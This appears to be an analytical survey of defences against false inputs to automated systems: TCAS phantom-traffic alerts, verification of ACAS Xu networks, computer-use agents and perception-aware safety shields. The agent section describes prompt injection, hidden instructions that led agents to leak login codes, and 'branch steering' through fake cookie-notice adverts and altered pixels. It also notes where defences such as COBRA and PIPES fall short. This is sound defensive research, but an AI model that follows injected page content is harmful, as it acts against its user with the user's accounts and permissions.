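The paper's abstract describes "compelling evidence" of a cyber-attack, but its discussion names no culprit and accepts that a counter-drone system could have produced the signals. Such a system might create false traffic on purpose to keep aircraft out of protected airspace, so the official explanation and the ghost-aircraft explanation may both be true. Random interference would be unlikely to produce the same altitude in 106 of 110 messages, which is good evidence that something sent well-formed false replies. The data cannot show whether anyone meant to alarm the airliners, but TCAS would have given the same orders either way.

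### A weakness thought to be confined to the laboratory

In January 2025, weeks before the alerts, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a notice about false TCAS alerts, which another team led by Longo had already produced in a laboratory. According to Longo and colleagues, CISA considered the weakness difficult to exploit outside a laboratory, not exploitable remotely and unlikely to matter in practice, and said that no mitigation was available. *Unknown Target* disputes CISA's assessment of the risk and its claim about mitigation.

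The March alerts are strong evidence of the risk, whoever caused them, because false traffic from outside the aircraft reached airliners in normal service. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary criminal could do the same, particularly if the source was a government system next to the approach path. The researchers used their own transmitter only inside a shielded enclosure, because sending such signals in the open is prohibited, and its output was too weak to pass one part of a standard equipment test. They have not demonstrated a stronger transmitter, though they see no engineering obstacle to building one.

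As a mitigation, the paper proposes using the broadcast data to locate a false transmitter. In simulations of the kind of attack it considers most likely, the median location error was 855 metres. At Reagan airport, the second affected airliner received its alert within 40 minutes of the first, so the authorities could have had a search area within the hour. This might have ended the incident sooner, but it would not have helped a crew that had just heard "descend". CISA's statement that there is no mitigation still seems right for an individual flight. According to the paper, the agency is updating its notice.

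Preventing the false alerts would be harder, because TCAS has no way to check who sent a reply. Cryptographic signatures would require new equipment on aircraft around the world. Until every aircraft had it, TCAS would have to accept unsigned replies, which an attacker could send. The false traffic in March already looked like an aircraft with an old type of transponder that reports altitude but not identity. If TCAS ignored these transponders, it would stop protecting airliners from the real aircraft that carry them.

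Another option is to ignore traffic that does not also broadcast its own position. Modern airliners broadcast theirs, but according to Funk, the Army helicopter in the January collision had not transmitted location data for 730 days. This filter would have discarded a real threat along with the false ones.

### What the low-altitude rules prevented

An order to descend is dangerous near the ground, whether or not the traffic is real. TCAS therefore removes orders from the menu as an aircraft gets lower. The FAA gives these heights:

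| Height above ground | What TCAS suppresses |
|---|---|
| Below 1,450 feet | "Increase descent" |
| Below 1,100 feet | "Descend" as well |
| Below 1,000 feet | All resolution advisories |
| Below 500 feet | Spoken traffic advisories as well |

Each limit has a margin of 100 feet either way, so that TCAS does not keep switching back and forth. An aircraft coming in to land stops receiving orders at 900 feet, and one climbing after take-off starts receiving them at 1,100 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (2026). If TCAS is displaying "descend" when the aircraft reaches the limit for that order, it changes the order to "do not climb".

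These rules are a gate with a separate input, the height measured by a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground. False transponder replies change where the traffic seems to be but not the measured height, just as the umbrella in the drone experiments could not influence a rangefinder.

The gate can still fail if the altimeter is wrong. SKYbrary's *TCAS II RA at Very Low Altitude* reproduces a warning from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, about a resolution advisory issued only 100 feet above the ground, apparently because of faulty altimeter data. TCAS stops working if the altimeter fails completely, so the danger is an altimeter that keeps running but gives the wrong height.

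The gate did not stop the false orders on 1 March, because the airliners were at about 1,200 feet, just above the limit for "descend". But it restricted how far those orders could take them. Suppose an airliner is 1,200 feet above the river on a three-degree approach at 80 metres per second, losing about 14 feet every second. TCAS orders a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and the pilot responds after five seconds. The order ends 7 to 11 seconds after it began, when the airliner is between 1,100 and 1,000 feet, depending on the margin. The airliner is then only 10 to 55 feet below its normal path.

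Without the gate, the order could have continued for as long as the false traffic did. An aircraft descending at 25 feet per second from 1,200 feet would reach the ground in 48 seconds. A separate terrain warning, which takes priority over TCAS, should sound before then, but the low-altitude rules mean the crew does not have to rely on that warning alone.

The same rules also suppress true warnings. In the January collision, the airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the impact but no order to climb or descend, because the airliner was too low. The NTSB found that TCAS had worked as designed. An order might not have saved the aircraft, but the rules block orders at that height whether the traffic is real or false.

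Lowering the limits would allow more true warnings near the ground, but it would also let false traffic push an aircraft lower. Investigators believe that the newer systems ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr could have significantly reduced the risk of the January collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. Any improvement from ACAS Xa would have to come from something other than lower limits, because the FAA states that it keeps the same limits as TCAS.

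### What a proof about ACAS Xu covers

A different approach is to prove that the system chooses correctly from its menu. Researchers have tried this extensively with ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu has five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

The original design stores its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a version that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, which need about three megabytes. Each network covers one previous advisory and one of nine ranges for the time until the aircraft are at similar altitudes. It takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores every advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the best score.

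*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving facts about these networks. The user specifies a region *X* of possible inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable advisories, and the method tries to establish that

> *N(x) ∈ Y* for every *x* in *X*,

where *N(x)* is the advisory the network chooses for input *x*. A property of this kind might require that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Tests on sample inputs could miss an error that lies between two samples, but a proof covers every input in the region. Ten such properties have become a common test for verification methods, including the one in *UR4NNV* (2024).

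A proof like this becomes a triggering guarantee if the attacker cannot push the measurements out of the region. In the notation of the first section, where *B(s)* contains every observation the attacker can produce in the real situation *s*,

> if *B(s)* lies within *X*, then every advisory the attacker can cause lies within *Y*.

The advisories in *Y* must also be right for the real situation. If both conditions hold, small measurement errors cannot cause a wrong turn. This is useful because these networks can be sensitive to such errors. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports slight input changes that flipped one network's advice from strong right to strong left. Experts on ACAS Xu regarded these as unimportant border cases. That is plausible where either turn would avoid a collision, but such a flip would not be acceptable everywhere.

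The errors on 1 March were large, since the false replies created an aircraft a few hundred metres away when none was nearby. Suppose someone did the same to a drone that uses ACAS Xu, placing a phantom aircraft close on its left, and that researchers had proved the network always advises "strong right" for such inputs. The network would give that advice and the proof would still be valid, but the drone would turn to avoid an aircraft that doesn't exist, perhaps towards a crane that has no transponder. Verification even makes this attack more predictable, because an attacker who can choose the input knows which advisory will follow.

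Even with true inputs, correct individual decisions do not guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other, because an encounter involves a series of decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an instant response to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and another aircraft that only flies straight, and still found the neural networks unsafe. They studied an early prototype, so other versions of ACAS Xu may not have the same fault. But their result does show that proofs about single advisories can leave out the most important question, whether the aircraft collide.

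Designers can also make the system allow for imperfect measurements. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, assigns probabilities to a range of possible positions and speeds for the other aircraft. This helps with ordinary sensor noise, and a later section examines shields that handle uncertainty similarly. But a range of positions and speeds doesn't cover the possibility that the aircraft doesn't exist. Unless the designers also allow for false traffic, the system will treat a phantom that keeps reporting the same altitude as a real aircraft with unusually good measurements.

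## Computer-use agents steered down approved branches

*Computer-use agents* are programs in which an AI model looks at a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard for a user. Their menu of actions is short: click at a position, type text, press a key, scroll. But the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, unlike a TCAS order to climb, which means the same thing in every cockpit. One click can open a harmless tab or confirm an irreversible bank transfer, so restricting an agent to these actions rules out almost nothing that a person could do at the same computer. Researchers have therefore tried to give each task a narrower menu, in the form of a plan that the agent cannot change once it has seen the screen.

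### Instructions hidden in the page

An ordinary agent repeatedly looks at the screen, chooses an action and carries it out. The model receives the user's request together with everything on the page, including adverts, reviews and messages from strangers. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in that content and the model follows them as if they came from the user, much as some robots follow commands printed on signs.

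*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) explains that browsers have long let each part of a page do only what its type and origin allow, so a paragraph of text cannot send a request. An agent turns the page into a screenshot or plain text, in which a stranger's advert looks much like the site's own checkout button. The paragraph still cannot send a request, but it can mislead the agent, which acts with the user's logins and permissions. Hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments have already led agents in public use to leak login codes and credit card numbers.

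Developers also train models to ignore such instructions, with growing success. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that no attacks on its browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These measured rates don't guarantee that future attacks will fail, and a model that ignores every hidden instruction may still be misled by a false statement. The designs below aim for guarantees that hold even if an attacker can mislead the model at will.

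### A plan written before the screen appears

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. A planner receives the user's request but no untrusted content. A second, quarantined model processes that content but cannot choose the agent's next step. In CaMeL, a 2025 system based on this idea, the planner writes all the steps in advance as a program, and ordinary software carries them out.

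This suits an agent with a few well-defined tools, such as one for sending email. A screen is harder to plan for, because the planner doesn't know whether the browser is open or whether a pop-up is in the way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for each possibility it could foresee. The plans in their system, CaMeL-NOVA, repeat a simple pattern:

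1. The vision model describes the current screen.
2. A language model compares the description with a condition that the planner wrote, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. The software takes the matching branch. If the branch includes a click, the vision model finds the position of the target.

The plans averaged 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on a benchmark with well-defined tools. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a model's reading of the screen, and an attacker might influence which path the plan takes at any of those 24.

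This design doesn't work for requests like "do whatever my boss's email asks", because the planner cannot write the steps without reading the email. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis that found no such request in WebArena, a common set of web tasks. Ordinary code could process the data in 81% of the tasks. The other 19% needed a model to interpret some text along the way, but not to choose the steps. Real users' requests are probably more open-ended than those in a benchmark.

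### Planned actions and authorised outcomes

*Control-flow integrity* means that the agent takes only actions in the plan. It is a reachability guarantee with the plan as the menu. *Data-flow integrity* means that outcomes stay within what the user authorised, even when the agent's choices depend on untrusted content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes a similar distinction, counting an injection as successful if the agent makes a call outside the plan or if the attacker corrupts a value the plan uses.

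Data-flow integrity overlaps only partly with a triggering guarantee. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a builder £180 if a booking site shows that the job is finished, and otherwise to send a reminder. Paying someone else, paying £1,800, or paying the builder for an unfinished job would all violate data-flow integrity, the last because the user authorised payment only if the job was finished. Fixed limits on the recipient and the amount can prevent the first two errors without any knowledge of the job. Preventing the third requires a triggering guarantee, because the recipient and amount are correct and the payment is only too early.

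Many defences guarantee only control-flow integrity. On WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections on websites, no attacks succeeded against Baya, the agent built by Chow and colleagues, while attacks on two ordinary agents succeeded 16.2% and 25.5% of the time. But Baya's guarantee covers only attacks that add new actions, not those that trick the agent into buying a counterfeit instead of the genuine product.

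### A false cookie notice

Foerster and colleagues call the remaining weakness *branch steering*. The attacker changes the vision model's output so that the agent takes a harmful branch already in the plan.

The main example uses the cookie notices that European privacy rules require. A notice can block the page, so plans for browser tasks include an early branch that checks for one and clicks to accept it. In the attack, an advert looks like a cookie notice. The model wrongly detects a notice, the software enters the cookie branch, and the vision model returns the position of the fake button. The agent's click then opens the attacker's website.

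This is an appearing attack, like the posters that cars misidentified as speed limit signs. The advert contains no instruction to leave the task, and the click was in the plan, so control-flow integrity holds. The plan called for a click on the site's own notice, but the software receives only a pair of screen coordinates.

Foerster and colleagues tested two checks. One compares the vision model's answer with the page's document object model (DOM), the underlying structure in which a simple banner sits inside a section labelled "Advertisement". The other adds an independent model that examines the screenshot for signs of deception. They tested this second check on a more flexible type of advert, which lets the advertiser replace the label that the DOM check relies on.

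| Check | Type of advert | Attacks flagged | False alarms, all tasks | False alarms, browser tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOM check | Simple banner | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 8 |
| Second-model check | Flexible banner | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | 3 of 8 |

These results are not enough to rank the checks, because the attacks differed and ten runs is a small sample. Some unflagged attacks also failed, because the plan looked only for real buttons, which a simple banner cannot contain. The false alarms accumulated over up to five attempts per task, and nearly all came from genuine cookie notices that a check mistook for fakes. Even so, a user would face frequent interruptions in browser tasks from a check that catches about half of the attacks.

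A second attack got past both checks, even at a setting that accepted many false alarms. The researchers altered the pixels of a banner on a drug-information site, and the vision model selected a link to a particular drug instead of the database the user wanted. Its output included a plausible reason for the choice. This white-box attack was demonstrated on a single page, so the result doesn't establish how often such attacks would work.

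The plan still makes serious harm harder. An attacker can send the agent to the wrong website by misleading just one search for a button. To steal money, the attacker needs a task that already includes a payment, and must mislead the model consistently about at least two things, such as the recipient and the confirmation button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something.

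It is easy to underestimate how much the restriction reduces task completion. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks, the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.4% alone and 29.0% as part of CaMeL-NOVA, which the paper presents as a 19% improvement. But the model had one attempt per task alone and three as part of CaMeL-NOVA. On the first attempt, CaMeL-NOVA completed about 22%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the vision model, it completed 57% of the tasks that Claude could do alone when given five attempts, and 28% on the first attempt.

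The checks also raised model charges for 17 tasks, with up to five attempts each, from $5.40 without a check to $11.57 with the DOM check and $18.37 with the second-model check.

### Limits on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, measures branch steering more systematically. It introduces STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks that range from bank transfers to changes in medication doses. Testing some tasks under several attacks gave 199 attack cases, and other agents could run 74 of these. The attacks succeeded in 67 of the 74 cases (90.5%) against an ordinary agent and in 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA.

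A difference of two cases is no evidence that the plan helped. However, both agents used UI-TARS-1.5-7B to read the screen, and a stronger vision model might have resisted more of the attacks. Eight of the nine attacks designed to add an unplanned action succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA, even though its design rules out such actions. This is probably because the benchmark counts harmful outcomes, and a planned click on the wrong target can produce one.

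None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, the researchers' own defence. COBRA keeps the branching plan and adds limits to each branch before the agent sees the screen. The planner lists the websites each branch may contact and, where it has a description of the site, the operations and values the branch may use there.

A separate program, called a proxy, then checks the requests that leave the computer rather than the clicks that produced them. If a branch allows a price of $40, for example, the proxy blocks a request with a price of $80. The limits of an outer branch still apply inside an inner one, and a branch's permissions expire when the agent leaves it. The same rules cover calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets websites offer tools directly to agents.

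Let β(*o*) be the branch that the plan selects after observation *o*, and let *C(b)* be the set of operations that branch *b* permits. As before, *B(s)* contains every observation the attacker can produce in the real situation *s*. If the proxy enforces the limits correctly, the harm from any one operation is at most

> *max { c(s, a) : a ∈ C(b), b ∈ β(B(s)) }*.

COBRA lowers this cap by making each *C(b)* small. It does little to *B(s)*, so the attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. With a triggering guarantee, β(*B(s)*) would contain only the branch that fits the real situation. The example of the builder shows the difference:

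| Protection | Worst result for the user |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Anything the user's accounts allow |
| Branching plan | A payment to the wrong person or of the wrong amount |
| Branching plan with COBRA's limits | £180 to the builder for an unfinished job |
| Triggering guarantee | No payment until the job is finished |

Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that checking a request against its limits does not establish whether the branch's condition is true. As a partial remedy, if COBRA's planner detects that an important value or condition can come only from untrusted content, it should ask the user about it before the agent starts. In the example, it would ask whether the job is finished and treat the answer as trusted input.

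In tests with missing values, such as a delivery address, the planner asked a question in 20 of the 22 cases that called for one and in none of the 11 that did not. In follow-up runs without an attack, the agent completed 10 of 11 tasks when a simulated user supplied the value. When the user told it to use the address already on file, it stopped safely every time but completed none of the tasks. Because these tests covered missing values, they do not show that the planner would reliably notice a doubtful condition such as "the job is finished".

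### Restricting the website or the operation

Results from WASP provide the clearest evidence that COBRA works mainly by shrinking the action menu. The same attacks were run under two levels of restriction.

| What COBRA restricts | Successful attacks that used another website | Successful attacks on the same website | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites only | 0 of 5 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 19 |
| Websites and operations | 0 of 5 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 19 |

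In one case, the user asks the agent to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The injected text is meant to make the agent add an access key to a project instead. Both operations use the same website, so a list of approved websites cannot block one and allow the other. A list of approved operations allows the comment and blocks the key.

In another test, on the OS-Harm benchmark, the researchers removed the model's judgement by telling an ordinary agent to obey any injected instructions on the screen. All 21 requests to unauthorised websites went through without the proxy, but none did with it, and the legitimate operations still worked.

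This protection is valuable because it doesn't depend on a model reading the screen correctly. It can be enough on its own if every remaining option is tolerable in every situation the attacker can bring about, which is the first section's condition for a safe menu. Limits on recipients and amounts bring many errands close to meeting that condition. They help much less when a plan chooses between two medication doses based on a test result, because both doses have to be on the menu and the wrong one could injure the patient.

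The stricter setting needs a *sitemap*, which here means a list of a site's operations and the data each one accepts. Websites rarely publish one, so the researchers built a tool that drafts sitemaps by exploring a site. Its drafts included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks. People still have to review the drafts and update them when a site changes.

A language model writes the limits, and it can make mistakes. Zingrillo and colleagues compared 30 sets of limits with ones they had written by hand, and 28 gave the right decision on every test. Of the other two, one blocked a legitimate operation and one allowed an unauthorised operation. With one set in 30 too loose, the true share of such sets could be from about 0.1% to 17%. The proxy enforces whatever limits it is given, so the guarantee covers the limits as written, which may differ from what the user meant.

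### Attacks that look like permitted requests

Across four published benchmarks, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. Eight of the 23 failures involved weaknesses it was not designed to cover, such as bugs in the software that connects agents to tools. In the other 15, the attack produced requests that the proxy could not distinguish from legitimate ones.

In 13 of these, the agent made the correct tool call, but a compromised server did something harmful with it. In the last two, both from WASP, the user had authorised a comment, and the proxy could check where the comment went but not whether its content was acceptable.

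Prices can cause a similar problem. A checkout request may contain only product numbers, with the total shown only on the screen. The proxy then has no price to check, and the vision model must distinguish the shop's price from a figure in an advert or a review. Some actions also bypass the proxy, as when a desktop program changes a file or sends email through its own connection.

The proxy also does not prevent repeated requests, because it does not count the ones it permits. If a plan retries a payment after a lost confirmation, both payments could go through. The researchers did not test this case.

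Zingrillo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how COBRA works and learns from failed attempts, but they report no experiment with one. That gap matters little for requests outside the limits, because rewording a web page does not change the proxy's rules. It matters more inside the limits, where an attacker with many attempts could look for tasks with loose limits, or for false information that leads to the most damaging permitted branch. The result of zero in 199 is strong evidence about the proxy's checks but much weaker evidence about what a persistent attacker could do within the limits.

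### The cost in completed tasks

The next table shows how many of 361 computer tasks each pairing of models completed within five attempts. The ordinary agent is the screen-reading model working alone.

| Planner in COBRA | Model that reads the screen | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 | OpenCUA-7B | 23.8% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | OpenCUA-32B | 30.7% | 33.2% |
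| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |

COBRA appears to improve the first three agents, but those rows also add GPT-5, a much stronger model than the ones reading the screen. The last two rows use the same model throughout, so they better show how much the defence reduces performance. Kimi K2.5 lost about 17 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 about 12. Sonnet's largest loss was on spreadsheets, where it completed 14 of 47 tasks, down from 35. In the code editor VS Code it completed 18 of 23, up from 14, so planning without seeing the screen doesn't always hurt.

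Model charges averaged $0.33 per task for GPT-5 with UI-TARS and $0.63 for Sonnet in both roles. Sonnet as an ordinary agent cost $0.29, but that figure covers only one attempt, while COBRA's includes repeated attempts.

COBRA restricted only websites in all these runs, the setting that let 14 of 19 WASP attacks through. Stricter limits may not interfere much more with legitimate tasks. In a small test with automatically drafted sitemaps, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks it had completed without them. On STEER-Bench, where it used the stricter limits for some tasks, it blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs without an attack.

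Planners can recover some of the lost tasks by preparing more alternatives. Merging five plans into one raised first-attempt completion from 78 to 105 of the 361 tasks. However, each added branch may give an attacker another route to choose. In the formula above, a new branch can raise the cap on harm but never lower it, so fallback routes need limits as tight as those on the main route.

### Screening what the agent reads

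A different kind of defence works on what the agent observes instead of what it does. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The restaurant that is actually rated highest has a 4.5. A restaurant rated 3.9 adds a claim to its own description tags that the platform now rates it 4.9, and the agent orders there. A second model that reviews the agent's actions does not flag the order, because it makes sense if the rating is true.

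PIPES uses a language model to screen each part of a tool's response before the agent reads it. The model checks whether the part contains the kind of information that belongs there and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For example, a restaurant's tags may describe its food but not set its platform rating, so PIPES removes any claim about the rating from the tags. In the notation used above, PIPES shrinks *B(s)*, while COBRA shrinks *C(b)*.

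Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES against an automated attacker that adapted its attacks. It had up to ten attempts at each case, and after each failure it received the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. PIPES cut the attacker's average success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% when the agent used the open model Gemma 4 31B, and from 21.6% to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. On average, the agents performed no worse on ordinary tasks.

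Reviewing actions was much less effective in some settings. With Gemma, attacks still succeeded 29% to 50% of the time on three groups of delivery, in-store and travel tasks, compared with 0% to 7% under PIPES. *Harness Matters* (2026) also warns against relying on action filters alone, because many unsafe steps look like harmless clicks when the agent takes them.

These results are encouraging, but they do not transfer directly to the false cookie notice. The tests used responses from software tools, which arrive in labelled parts, whereas a screenshot has no labels showing who wrote what. The attacker in these tests could also change only one part of one response. PIPES relies on a model's judgement, so the low attack success rates measured in the tests do not amount to a triggering guarantee.

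Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which party created each element of a web page and shows the elements to the model one at a time, so that the text of an advert cannot influence a decision about the checkout button. In tests on 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could only produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT asks the user before it acts on anything from a third party, so it should also ask before clicking a fake cookie notice in an advert, but the user would then have to recognise that the notice is fake.

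*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) hides untrusted text completely from the main model. The agent can ask a quarantined model about the text, but the answer must be a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. An answer in one of these forms can't carry an injected instruction, but it can still be false. If the agent asks whether a builder has finished a job before it pays him, a false "yes" is enough to trigger the payment.

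PIPES has the same limitation, because it checks whether a claim comes from the right source, not whether it is true. If the booking site lets builders report when a job is finished, a dishonest builder can put a false report where PIPES looks for one. Unless COBRA's planner had first asked the user about the job, COBRA would then allow the payment, because £180 to that builder is within its limits.

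## Shields that remove unsafe actions when the state is uncertain

False reports can mislead agents that play simple games as well as computer-use agents. The games are easier to analyse because the menu has only a few moves and researchers know exactly which states are dangerous. Researchers also use these agents to test shields, which use a model of the surroundings to block actions that could lead to an unsafe state.

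### A few joystick moves

McMahan and colleagues trace the first attacks on game-playing neural networks to 2017, when several groups showed that small changes to the picture could make an agent choose bad moves. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early defence and tested it on five Atari games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in which the agents had between 3 and 18 joystick actions. The attacker knew the agent's network and changed each pixel by at most 0.003, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image if the network's scale runs from 0 to 1.

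The defence used a second network to predict each frame from earlier frames and the agent's moves. If the agent would act very differently on the predicted frame than on the one it received, the system treated the received frame as altered and used the prediction instead. This worked better than three detectors designed for single images. But the tested attacker did not know about the defence, and one who did could have tried to mislead the prediction as well. Attacks have also become more precise. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that make an agent follow a whole policy chosen by the attacker.

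### Into the lava

McMahan and colleagues show how much damage false perception can do by itself. Their agent has 20 steps to cross a 10 × 10 grid between opposite corners. At each step it can move left, right, up or down, or stay still. It earns one point for each step that ends at the goal and loses 20 for entering lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible score is 3.

The attacker could act only in two regions, near the other two corners. Falsifying only the agent's perceived position reduced the score from 3 to −100, the equivalent of five lava penalties. Overriding the agent's commands reduced it further, to −160, but moving the agent to a different cell reduced it only to 0.

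The researchers also computed a defence, a route that passes between the two regions and still scores 3. It keeps the agent out of *A*, the first section's name for the set of states in which the attacker can act. Avoiding both regions doesn't lower the score on this grid because one of the shortest routes happens to pass between them. If the attacker could act everywhere, no such route would exist.

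### How to build a shield

A shield does not need to know the attacker's regions, but it does need a model of the surroundings. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers list the states that matter for safety, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. A program then calculates the risk of taking action *a* in state *s*:

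> *risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)*

The sum runs over all next states *s′*, and *r(s′)* is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from *s′*. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. The paper's sample code uses a 5% threshold and calculates risk 15 steps ahead.

The shield has to look ahead because harm can become unavoidable before it occurs. For example, a robot might move forward one row at a time and be able to shift by at most one lane with each move. If lava covers lanes 2 to 4 of the next row, a robot in lane 3 cannot avoid it. The shield must therefore block the earlier move into lane 3.

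With a threshold of zero, the calculation starts with all the states that are not themselves unsafe. It removes any state in which every action might lead out of the set, and repeats this until no such state remains. The robot can stay safe indefinitely from any of the remaining states, and the shield allows only actions that keep it among them. TCAS's altitude rules and the collision filters on robot arms also restrict actions according to the state, though their designers wrote the rules or formulas directly.

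A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, it needs a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. Pranger and Könighofer's software can also assume that other players in the game make the most dangerous moves possible. This protects against hostile moves but not against false observations, which make the function return the wrong state.

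### A correct shield in the wrong lane

Suppose the rolling robot has five lanes, with lava beyond both outer lanes and a pool in lane 3 of the next row. The rows after that are clear.

| Real lane | Safe moves | Fatal move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight, right | Left |
| 2 | Left, straight | Right |
| 3 | Left, right | Straight |
| 4 | Straight, right | Left |
| 5 | Left, straight | Right |

A shield that follows this table is correct for every lane. Suppose the robot is in lane 3 and an attacker makes its camera software report lane 2. The shield then allows left and straight, and going straight takes the robot into the pool. It also blocks right, which would have been safe. A proof that the shield is correct would still be valid, because going straight is safe in lane 2.

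The repair is to stop relying on a single state. Let *S(o)* be the set of all states consistent with observation *o*, and let *safe(s)* be the actions that the ordinary shield allows in state *s*. The new shield allows an action only if it is safe in every one of those states:

> *allowed(o) = { a ∈ M : a ∈ safe(s) for every s in S(o) }*

If a report of lane 2 means the true lane must be 2 or 3, the shield permits only a move to the left, which is safe in both.

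"Consistent" has to allow for the attacker. In the notation of the first section, *B(s)* contains every observation the attacker can produce in state *s*, so the right set is

> *S(o) = { s : o ∈ B(s) }*.

The real state is then always in *S(o)*, so no attack covered by *B(s)* can make the shield permit an action that is unsafe in the real state. This is a triggering guarantee for harmful actions, and it holds even if the attacker fully controls which permitted action the agent chooses. But if the attacker can produce any observation in any state, *S(o)* contains every state, and the shield permits only actions that are safe in every state. Camera input then can't expand the set of permitted actions, and the system again needs a menu that is safe by itself.

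### When no move is left

The larger *S(o)* becomes, the fewer actions remain. The table shows what happens to the robot in lane 2 as its camera becomes less reliable.

| Lanes consistent with the observation | Moves that are safe in all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | Left, straight |
| 2 and 3 | Left |
| 1, 2 and 3 | None |

Each lane has two safe moves out of three, but if the robot's position is uncertain by one lane in each direction, the shield removes all three. Researchers call a robot with no allowed moves *stuck*, even if, like this one, it is still moving.

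The designer has to decide in advance what happens next. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking another reading, going straight, halting or alerting a person. Another reading helps if it makes *S(o)* smaller. For example, left would become available again if a trusted sensor ruled out lane 1, and straight would if it ruled out lane 3. Halting is an option only if the robot can stop and is somewhere safe to do so.

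When no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's software allows the least risky ones. Suppose that the probabilities of lanes 1, 2 and 3 are 25%, 50% and 25%. Left is fatal only in lane 1 and straight only in lane 3, so each carries a risk of 25%, while right carries a risk of 50%. If the robot chooses left, an attacker who knows this in advance can wait until the robot is in lane 1. If the robot instead chooses among all three moves at random, the risk is one in three in every lane, and the attacker cannot raise it. Allowing only the actions with the lowest estimated risk may therefore not be the best fallback against an attacker.

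An attacker who can make the perceived state ambiguous can trigger the fallback at will. The fallback therefore needs as much scrutiny as any other action on the menu, as the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco showed.

### Conformal shielding

Applying the rule requires a way to estimate *S(o)* from a camera image. Scarbro and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, which turns a network's single best guess into a set of possible states. The researchers run the trained network on a separate collection of labelled images, called calibration data, and measure how well the true state scores in each. They then choose a cut-off that the true state passes in, say, 95% of cases. For a new image, the predicted set contains every state that passes the cut-off, so an ambiguous image usually gives a larger set. The method guarantees that

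> *P(the true state is in the predicted set) ≥ 1 − α*,

where α is 5% in this example. The guarantee assumes that new images are *exchangeable* with the calibration images, which roughly means that both come from the same source and that their order carries no information.

The researchers tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft on a taxiway. The robot could go left, straight or right, and it moved forward with every choice. They collected 5,500 images, used 15% of them for calibration, and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. A run failed if the robot left the taxiway or turned too far. They used a probabilistic model of the robot to calculate how often it would fail or get stuck in up to 30 steps.

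The robot generally failed less often with conformal sets than with a shield that relied on the network's best guess. With 95% sets, it was sometimes also more likely to complete the run. With 99% and 99.5% sets, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than without conformal sets.

The abstract says that the method provides "local safety", meaning that each permitted action is probably safe, but the paper leaves the proof to future work. The proof is difficult because the robot's own behaviour affects which images it receives. The calibration images may not represent the positions that a shielded robot visits, so exchangeability can fail even without an attacker.

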